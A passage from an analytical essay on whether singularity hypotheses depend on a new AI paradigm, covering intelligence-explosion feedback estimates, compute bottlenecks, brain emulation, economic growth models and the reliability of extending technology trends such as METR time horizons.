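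The result for chess and Go depends on the scale, though. Those studies use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Ord uses the same example to show that "linear" and "exponential" can describe identical progress. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and a year later METR published the time horizon, which has risen that way. It covers a fairly narrow range of work, so he could reasonably reply that it doesn't measure general intelligence. But it counts against the claim that performance has grown at best linearly on almost any measure.

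Thorstad is more convincing when he criticizes the evidence that proponents have offered. The philosopher David Chalmers assumed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that a single example from the beginning of computing can't show that the pattern will hold through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

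*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts part of this criticism. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that AI could still improve itself enough within a short time to matter for safety. This seems a fair response to Thorstad, who doubts that a machine will become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person. His reasons for doubt get stronger the further growth has to continue, and they are weakest against a burst of a year or two.

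### Delegating tasks and speeding up progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal even though both transformed the world. They present this view as both a prediction and advice on how to treat AI.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work it delegates to AI. Narayanan responded in a note on the Substack account aisnakeoil that neither an intelligence explosion nor superintelligence follows from such a chart. Companies can delegate tasks without fully automating them, and can automate every task without automating the process that connects them. Automating that process might not speed up progress, and faster progress might not be self-reinforcing.

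Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected an explosion of software once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point. They release software somewhat faster, but he sees no clear improvement for users, and companies still need engineers. He expects the same in AI research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential work in between that is hard to specify.

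Narayanan sets aside AI's current weaknesses in creativity and judgment, because developers may soon overcome them. He is more concerned that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. He thinks AI may make this worse, since researchers who consult similar models will tend to have similar ideas. He also welcomes the human bottleneck, because it gives people a chance to stay in control.

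AI research may support his case less well than ordinary software does. A programmer can finish a feature that no customer wants, but an AI company can measure directly whether a new training method produces a better model for the same cost. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that automation has already sped up progress there, but they don't show whether the acceleration will sustain itself.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a more sweeping reply. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, expects that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which it builds ever better successors. It expects the resulting models to be so capable that present estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter. If that happens, Narayanan and Kapoor's observations about today's workplaces will be of little use. But the reply assumes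 a strong feedback loop, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, so it depends on the group's separate forecasts of how the loop would work.

### Estimates of the feedback

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate the strength of this feedback in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI systems could do all of AI research, from choosing questions to testing the results, while the supply of chips stayed the same. They concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guessed that such an explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Even the larger of these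 gains would fall far short of a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Software is only one possible feedback loop, since AI could also design better chips or help build more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The slower loops are thus more likely to sustain acceleration, so a forecaster with good reason to expect acceleration may have less reason to expect it soon.

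*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the loops. In its model, research in one field helps research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result if automation advanced quickly enough. But the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, and Ord's point about generation times applies to its final stage.

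Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, did not assume full automation. He objected to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he therefore tracked two kinds of progress separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it gets from a given amount of computing power. Improving efficiency alone makes the tasks that AI can't do the bottleneck, while improving capability alone means AI has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

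In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. From recent data he estimated these returns at 3.45 and 1.07, with wide margins of error, and an explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. Almost half of the uncertainty came from the speed of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects a lack of knowledge.

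Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared the feedback loop with what AI companies report. They measured capability on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They estimate that acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

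To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. At 15% per point, the staff would have been more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point seems to be rising, so the latest points may add more.

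This is compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, because AI can double the speed of research even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating it without more chips and staff.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts. If a piece of software uses half of what a chip can do, AI can at most double the software's efficiency, however good AI becomes at programming. An acceleration that depends on such improvements will stop when they run out. It might also stay narrow, with AI getting better at optimizing its own training but not at most other work. That would fall short of Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines surpass people in every intellectual activity.

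### Whether experiments would hold it back

Most of these estimates concern thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, which use a lot of computing power. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Tadepalli's 49% figure does not account for this.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily researchers' thinking can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments, and the usual condition for an explosion applies, that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

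They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. A simple model of this shift gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean computing power is not a serious bottleneck. But the leading models also became much larger. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the leading models, the cost of one experiment rose faster than pay, and the companies kept running them. A model that assumes experiments must be this large gave a σ of about zero, which would make an explosion driven by software alone very unlikely.

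We can't tell from the data which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training did. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much computing power in 2024 as its final training runs did. If the ratio of research to training changed a lot over the years, both values of σ could be wrong.

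Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so AI could keep speeding them up. Whether this helps depends on how developers use the better algorithms. They can train an equally good model in less time, which leaves room for more experiments. Or they can use the same computing power to train a better model, in which case an experiment at the new frontier takes as much computing power as before. Whitfill and Wu assume the latter in their second model.

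A more promising way around the bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict the behavior of a large model from one a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu found that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at such predictions. The benefits of some algorithms may also appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stop rising if computing power stays fixed, however good the algorithms become.

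Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that could reveal a lot about this. A company would randomly give some research teams more chips and others more researchers, or AI agents instead of researchers to save money. Until someone runs such an experiment, a software-only explosion remains possible but poorly supported, and the case for acceleration is stronger if the supply of chips grows too.

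### How this differs from the new-paradigm objection

The new-paradigm objection is about whether present methods can produce the AI that a singularity requires, while the criticism in this section is about what happens once someone has that AI. If an LLM took over all AI research tomorrow, the new-paradigm objection would lose most of its force, but Thorstad could still ask whether the returns to research were high enough for runaway growth. Byrnes, by contrast, rules out LLMs as a route to superintelligence but expects a new paradigm to lead to it quickly.

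Different evidence bears on the two criticisms. If LLMs stopped improving, that would support the new-paradigm objection, but we would still know little about λ or β for whatever replaced them. Better data on how much research each gain in efficiency requires would help settle the dispute over growth, even if everyone agreed that LLMs were enough to start runaway growth.

The objection to runaway growth overlaps with the objection about new paradigms. A new paradigm can bring a new supply of easy discoveries, as the transformer did, so diminishing returns within one approach don't necessarily end progress. But a long explosion might then require a series of new paradigms, each arriving before the easy discoveries from the last run out. Someone could accept that present methods are enough to start an explosion and still object that nobody knows whether AI would find the paradigms to continue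 it.

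## Whether every singularity hypothesis makes the assumption

The new-paradigm objection usually covers all singularity hypotheses, so one hypothesis that needs no new paradigm would refute it in that form. Forecasts from present trends are one candidate. Others are based on brain emulation, the enhancement of human intelligence and the extrapolation of long-run economic growth, none of which seems to require a theory of how to build an intelligent machine. Chalmers makes his argument without choosing a method.

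### Chalmers's extendible method

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument into explicit steps. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
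3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He makes an exception for what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision not to build these machines. The paper defines its terms and gives reasons for its premises, although a critic who heard him present the argument in a talk complained, in an account published by IEET, that he refused to define his terms and gave no reasons for his premises.

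Only premise 1 predicts that anyone will build AI. Chalmers supports it by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster. In 2010 he thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half.

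Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers argues that they will use an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If the first AI comes from a method that isn't extendible, Chalmers expects the AI to help people find an extendible method.

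So the new-paradigm objection can come up twice in this argument, because people may need one new paradigm to reach human level and another to get past it. Byrnes would probably deny that LLMs are extendible in this sense, because they learn by imitation. If that is right, Chalmers's fallback would require a new paradigm after all, although human-level machines could help look for it.

Chalmers also points out that the process could start with a system below human level, as long as it could design better versions of itself. For example, programming ability might be self-amplifying, and other abilities correlated with it would then rise too. This is close to what trend-based forecasters now expect from LLMs. The correlation is a further assumption, which Chalmers finds more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

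### Brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe how to copy a brain in three steps. Researchers would cut a preserved brain into very thin slices and scan them, use software to turn the images into a model of every cell and connection, and run the model on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom thought extrapolations of current technology might be enough. They contrasted emulation with AI, where nobody has a clear measure of how far away success is.

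Their main claim is that researchers could do all this without knowing why the brain is intelligent. A programmer can write software that imitates an old games console without understanding any of the games, as long as the software reproduces what the console's processor and memory do. To imitate a brain, researchers would need a list of its parts and connections, and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. An emulated brain would be on the third rung of the ladder of novelty, because it is a neural network that doesn't learn by deep learning. But researchers would copy its way of learning instead of inventing it.

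This works only if details below some level can be ignored. A computer program depends on ones and zeros but not on the exact voltages behind them. Turbulent water has no such level, because tiny movements affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like turbulent water. Most experts at their 2007 workshop guessed that a model of the cells' electrical activity, perhaps with some of their chemistry, would be detailed enough. Two thought that early emulations might have to include the shapes or positions of groups of proteins.

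In *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap* (2010), Clow leaned toward that more demanding view, though he admitted this was a gut instinct. He also objected that researchers have to learn much more about how the whole system works before they can tell which low-level details to collect. Sandberg and Bostrom partly agree, writing that emulation requires some understanding of function and that extra money can buy scanners and computers more easily than it can buy neuroscience.

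Scanning has improved a lot since then. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, mapping the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent maps of zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which covers over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

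A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron has halved about every five years since the worm map of 1986. At that rate, a human map would cost a billion dollars in the mid-2090s. This crude estimate is based on two data points and could easily be decades out in either direction. AI now does much of the tracing, which may speed up progress, but mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Still, nobody can make even a crude estimate like this for an unknown paradigm of AI.

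Turning a map into a working brain is a further step. Programmers quickly connected the fly map to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked how these demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensing to moving. The fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had learned a single track and hardly used its visual input.

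Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Nobody can reliably infer a neuron's function from its structure, or say which biological details an emulation has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom listed much the same uncertainties in 2008. So emulation may not require a theory of intelligence, but it does require answers to open scientific questions, and we can't use the falling price of brain maps to predict when those answers will come.

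In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many possible combinations of progress in computing, scanning, neuroscience and funding. He found a significant chance of brain emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

Even a perfect copy of a human brain would only be as intelligent as the original, so Chalmers doubts that emulation is an extendible method. Copies could run faster, work in large groups or undergo modifications that people would not risk on themselves, but he thinks going further would require another method.

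### Human enhancement

People could be made more intelligent even if AI research failed. Chalmers lists genetics, drugs, surgery, education and brain implants as possible means. Enhanced people might then find further enhancements that nobody else could have found.

Enhancement is an exception to the claim that every singularity hypothesis assumes a new paradigm of AI, but it is a weak route to a singularity. Chalmers suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core can only be a first stage, because neurons are slow and the brain's design may limit what it can do. Genetic enhancement is also slow to repeat. If each generation has to grow up before it can improve the next, a century leaves time for about four or five rounds. Ord's argument about generation times applies here, since growth can't run away if the rounds never get shorter.

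Implants could avoid the wait, because engineers can replace them more often than people can have children. But an implant that adds intelligence, rather than just passing signals along, has to perform some useful computation, and figuring out which one is more or less the original problem of AI.

### Long-run growth

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained a million years of population growth with two assumptions. More people means more inventions, since everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. And for most of history, technology limited how many people could stay alive. Together they imply that the growth rate of the population P is proportional to P itself:

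dP/dt = kP², so P(t) = 1/(k(T − t)).

This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at date T. The model includes no particular invention. Kremer also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people made faster technological progress.

The 1960 population forecast that Thorstad cited used a curve of this kind and put T on Friday, November 13, 2026. But Equitable Growth, a research center in Washington, notes that by Kremer's calculation the growth rate kept pace with population only until about 1950. People in richer countries had fewer children, so more technology no longer meant more inventors.

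Machines that replace human workers could restart the feedback. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports that standard economic models typically predict explosive growth if capital can substitute very well for labor. More machines produce more output, which pays for more machines. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls this kind of result trivial. In these models, output depends only on capital raised to a power α. The threshold for runaway growth is α = 1, just as it is r = 1 in Ord's equation. The models get close to that threshold by assuming that AI can do all human work, an assumption the critics of singularity forecasts doubt.

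The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) does not assume a new paradigm of AI. It describes history as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred version, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it is moving toward doubling every 6.3 years under industry. If the next jump in the growth rate is about as large as earlier ones, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson thought this could begin within a century. He mentioned computers and nanotechnology as possible causes, but the forecast doesn't depend on either.

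Hanson's dates are much less certain than his growth rates. Depending on which earlier era he used as a guide, the next transition should have come in 1976 or might not come until 2120. When he fitted his preferred model only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century. A simpler version predicted 35-fold growth, and output actually grew 37-fold.

The preferred model has since failed another check. In that model, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, when the formula implies growth of 5% to 6% a year, and rising. The world economy grows by about 3% a year. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

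The same history is also consistent with a smooth curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped when a new mode appeared. If Hanson is right about the jumps, his forecast requires a change as big as the invention of farming, larger than anything on the ladder.

### Comparing the hypotheses

The table lists what each hypothesis still needed when its author proposed it.

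| Hypothesis | What it needed | Rung | Does the author say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An understanding of the brain or of thought | 3 | Yes |
| Vinge | Better software, or one of his other routes | Any | Yes |
| Kurzweil | The brain's principles, put into software | 3 | Yes |
| Chalmers | Any extendible method | Any | Yes |
| Brain emulation | Better scans, and knowledge of which details matter | 3, but copied | Yes |
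| Human enhancement | Advances in biology or implants | None | Usually |
| Kremer's curve, extended to the future | A substitute for human inventors | None named | Kremer was explaining the past |
| Hanson | A change on the scale of farming or industry | None named | Yes, as an "if" |
| Byrnes | A learning algorithm like the cortex's | 3, possibly 2 | Yes |
| Trend-based forecasts | New training techniques at the recent rate | 1 | Usually |

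If a new paradigm means a successor to deep learning, not all singularity hypotheses depend on one. The hypotheses of Good, Kurzweil and Byrnes need one, or something close to it, but the trend-based forecasts don't, and enhancement doesn't need AI at all. If any major invention counts as a new paradigm, every hypothesis in the table needs at least one, and hardly any of these authors hide this.

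Critics and proponents also disagree about how many hypotheses make the assumption because some of these claims are conditional and others are forecasts. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would design better ones could be true even if nobody ever builds one, so his failed forecast for the twentieth century isn't evidence against it. Chalmers's premises 2 and 3 are conditional too. The new-paradigm objection applies mainly to forecasts, including his premise 1.

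A singularity hypothesis can also need some advance without needing a particular one that nobody has foreseen. Chalmers would accept machine learning, artificial evolution or emulation as a route to AI, and he doesn't rule out writing the program by hand. If each of these four routes has a 20% chance of success by some date, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If the same obstacle blocks all four, the probability may be no higher than 20%. So a long list of routes helps only if they can fail for different reasons. Some of the missing advances have also been foreseen, such as LeCun's world models and the scanners that Sandberg and Bostrom described in detail.

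### Nielsen's probabilities

A forecaster can also give an advance a probability without assuming that it will happen. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, broke Vinge's scenario into three events. A is human-level AI within 100 years, B is its rapid improvement to far beyond human level, and C is the transformation of the world that follows. Each can happen only if the one before it does, so

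p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A),

where p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen did not argue for exact values. He asked which values a reasonable person could defend.

| Probability | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(B\|A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(C\|B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| p(C) | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.01 to 0.51 |

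Nielsen thought that someone who put p(A) at 0.01 would need a deep insight into how human thought works and how it differs from what computers do, and that nobody had one. A value of 0.99 would be just as overconfident, because there might be an unknown obstacle.

The new paradigm is part of p(A). Let m be the probability that present methods are enough, and n the probability that a new paradigm arrives in time if they are not. Then

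p(A) = m + (1 − m)n.

A critic who is certain that present methods will fail sets m to zero, which leaves p(A) equal to n. If n is 0.3 and the other two probabilities are 0.5 each, a singularity within the century has a 7.5% chance. So accepting the objection's first two premises in full isn't enough to dismiss the singularity.

The method's weakness is that its result depends on how many steps you divide the story into. If Nielsen had used six steps, each with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the result would have run from one in a million to 53%. His ranges also mostly express ignorance, and a critic can fairly ask what evidence supports an n of 0.3 rather than 0.03. The result is best read as a reason not to be certain either way. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. He thinks the assumptions behind the singularity have had little detailed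 examination, but that people who find it unlikely could be wrong, and the stakes are high enough to justify discussing it.

### The critic's best answer

A critic can accept all these distinctions and reply that they save the singularity hypothesis by making it uninformative. A conditional claim avoids the objection only because it leaves out when the machine will arrive. "If someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion will follow" gives nobody a reason to expect an explosion in this century or the next. Chalmers's "within centuries" is only slightly more informative. Kurzweil's readers wanted to know about 2045, and any argument for that year has to include a reason to think the necessary inventions will exist by then.

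This seems right about dates, but even an undated conditional claim can give people a reason to prepare.

The critic can also argue that even forecasts that name no technology make the assumption when they extend a growth curve. Hanson's growth rates rose because people invented farming and then industry, so extending the pattern assumes another invention of that size. An analyst at Open Philanthropy observed that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Anyone who expects another burst is relying on discoveries that nobody can describe yet.

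This reply is very strong against Hanson, who had only two transitions between economic eras to generalize from. It is weaker against Kremer, because his model includes a cause that keeps producing inventions, a growing number of inventors. But around 1950 that cause stopped working as it had before. Runaway growth would now require most of the additional inventors to be machines, so the growth argument depends on the same judgments about AI as the other forecasts.

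## Whether a trend can be extended through inventions not yet made

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, even in principle, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no scientific method can predict what people will discover. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation because he couldn't know what people would later learn about producing food.

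Popper defended the premise about knowledge by arguing that if we knew today what we will only discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made the same point in *After Virtue* (1981) with the example of the wheel, which The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* summarizes. To predict the wheel, someone in the Stone Age would have had to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so would have invented it.

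Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has it now, but that doesn't tell us how much we can predict of what people will later accept. The article also mentions the reply that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. They knew what the invention would do, and MacIntyre's argument rules out only knowing how it would work.

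Another of Popper's arguments, which distinguishes laws from trends, is harder to answer. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, so known laws apply to it for a very long time. A trend holds only while the conditions behind it last, and it can reverse when they change. Popper didn't deny that trends exist or that observing them is useful. Both he and MacIntyre accepted modest predictions about society.

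A doubling time isn't a law of nature, but a forecaster can estimate how fast a technology will improve, within a realistic margin of error, without knowing which inventions will produce the improvement. How well this works can be tested against the historical record.

### Forecasts made with the future hidden

Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested several forecasting formulas on dozens of technologies, using data up to a given year to forecast later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. The best two formulas were a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. The forecasts got worse gradually as they reached further ahead. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the finding that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly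 with the length of the forecast, typically at 2.5% a year. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law was only slightly better and that the two formulas usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts, starting from every possible year and using the previous five yearly changes in cost to predict costs up to twenty years ahead.

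Their basic model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the drift, the average change per year, and nₜ is a random shock whose typical size is K. On a logarithmic scale, a steady percentage fall is a straight line. If you draw a line through the data, you assume that a bad year has no effect on the next one. In a random walk, each year starts where the last one ended, so shocks accumulate.

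Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and forecasts τ years ahead. The average squared error is then

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the last bracket comes from the accumulated shocks, which would be there even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The τ²/m comes from a small error in the estimated drift, which is repeated in every year of the forecast. A longer record reduces that error. The fraction in the middle accounts for K also being an estimate. Taking the square root gives the typical error, shown here in multiples of K.

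| Years ahead | Record of 7 yearly changes | Record of 40 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Farmer and Lafond report that the forecast errors for very different technologies followed a single distribution once they had rescaled them this way and allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Using that distribution, they estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Panels have since become much cheaper.

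This answers MacIntyre fairly well. The forecasts used no information about what engineers were working on, and many of the technologies depended on inventions made during the period. For example, the cost of DNA sequencing plunged after laboratories switched to a new generation of machines around 2008. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but found the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

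The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting, though. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. They decided this from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Someone in the 1960s might well have expected nuclear power to get cheaper, as experts did. For decades, the experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

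### Seven years of AI data

METR's record of time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, starts in 2019 and contains about seven yearly changes. The horizon doubled about every seven months until early 2025 and about every four months since, which averages roughly two doublings a year. The pace has been uneven, with 1.7 doublings a year at the older rate but about 4.5 for Anthropic's models in the year to early 2025 and three in the year after. A K of one doubling a year therefore seems reasonable, and possibly a little low.

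The horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026. At two doublings a year it would reach 640 hours, or four working months, by September 2028. According to the table, the typical error two years ahead is two doublings, which gives a range of 160 to about 2,500 hours. The 95% range is much wider, from about 42 hours (one working week) to 9,700 hours (nearly five working years), because a short record also makes the estimate of K unreliable.

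The faster, four-month rate would give a central forecast of 2,560 hours. But that rate is based on only two or three yearly changes, and the formula has no finite typical error with three or fewer. A forecaster can use monthly data instead, but a few months of releases provide little evidence of how much the pace varies between years. So the forecasts that reach a working year by the spring of 2028 may be right, but the record is too short to justify much confidence in the date.

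Even these ranges may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, with K equal to about three-quarters of the yearly improvement. At two doublings a year, K would be about 1.5 doublings and the errors would be 50% larger. AI also improves much faster than any technology in their data, which tracks costs rather than time horizons. The uncertainty applies in both directions, so it doesn't support certainty that AI will take decades to reach a time horizon of a working year, either.

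### How often technologies jump

A random walk describes ordinary fluctuations, but a new paradigm might cause a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for such jumps in the history of technology and measured each by how many years of progress at the old rate came at once. Of 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted only jumps that clearly departed from the earlier trend and still found ten of more than a century, including the first nuclear weapons.

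The study shows that century-sized jumps happen, but its count of 15 in 38 doesn't show how often to expect one among technologies in general. The researchers started from around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and AI Impacts (2019) warns that the cases are probably heavily skewed toward large jumps.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes the study hard to apply to AI. If time horizons double twice a year, ten years of progress is twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase. An overnight leap from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year would equal less than three years of progress, so AI Impacts would not even call it moderate. The kind of takeover Byrnes expects could therefore be extremely important without being unusual by this standard.

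The study also looked only for progress far above the trend. It gives some support to people who fear a sudden breakthrough, but it can't be used to estimate how often a trend stops because the next invention doesn't arrive, which is the main concern behind the new-paradigm objection.

### How many inventions the trend needed

A trend is easier to extend if many small inventions drive it. Suppose advances arrive at random, and a given period normally brings 100 small ones. The actual number will typically vary by about 10%. If the same progress normally comes from only two large advances, the number will typically vary by about 70%, and there is a 14% chance that none arrives in that period. So it matters a lot how many inventions produced the progress in AI so far.

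Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where gains from better algorithms came from. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000, halving it about every eight months.

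Gundlach and colleagues first removed or replaced the modern components of a small transformer one at a time, to see how much more computing power it then needed. Most of these changes raised the requirement by less than a factor of two. The gains from the components also overlapped, so going from an older design to a modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding estimates from other studies, such as for better training data, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

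Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks developers mostly used for language before 2017, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Because the transformer's advantage grew with scale, they extrapolated it to the computing power of typical notable models in 2023.

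| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they could estimate | 2.6× | 12% |

The gains multiply to about 3,360, and the shares are on a logarithmic scale. The second row refers to DeepMind's finding, published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, that developers had been making networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

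Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could explain to two ideas. They conclude that progress has been "more punctuated" than smooth exponential trends suggest, and that future gains may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. This is good evidence for the critics, since a forecaster who extended the efficiency trend in 2016 was unknowingly relying on the transformer.

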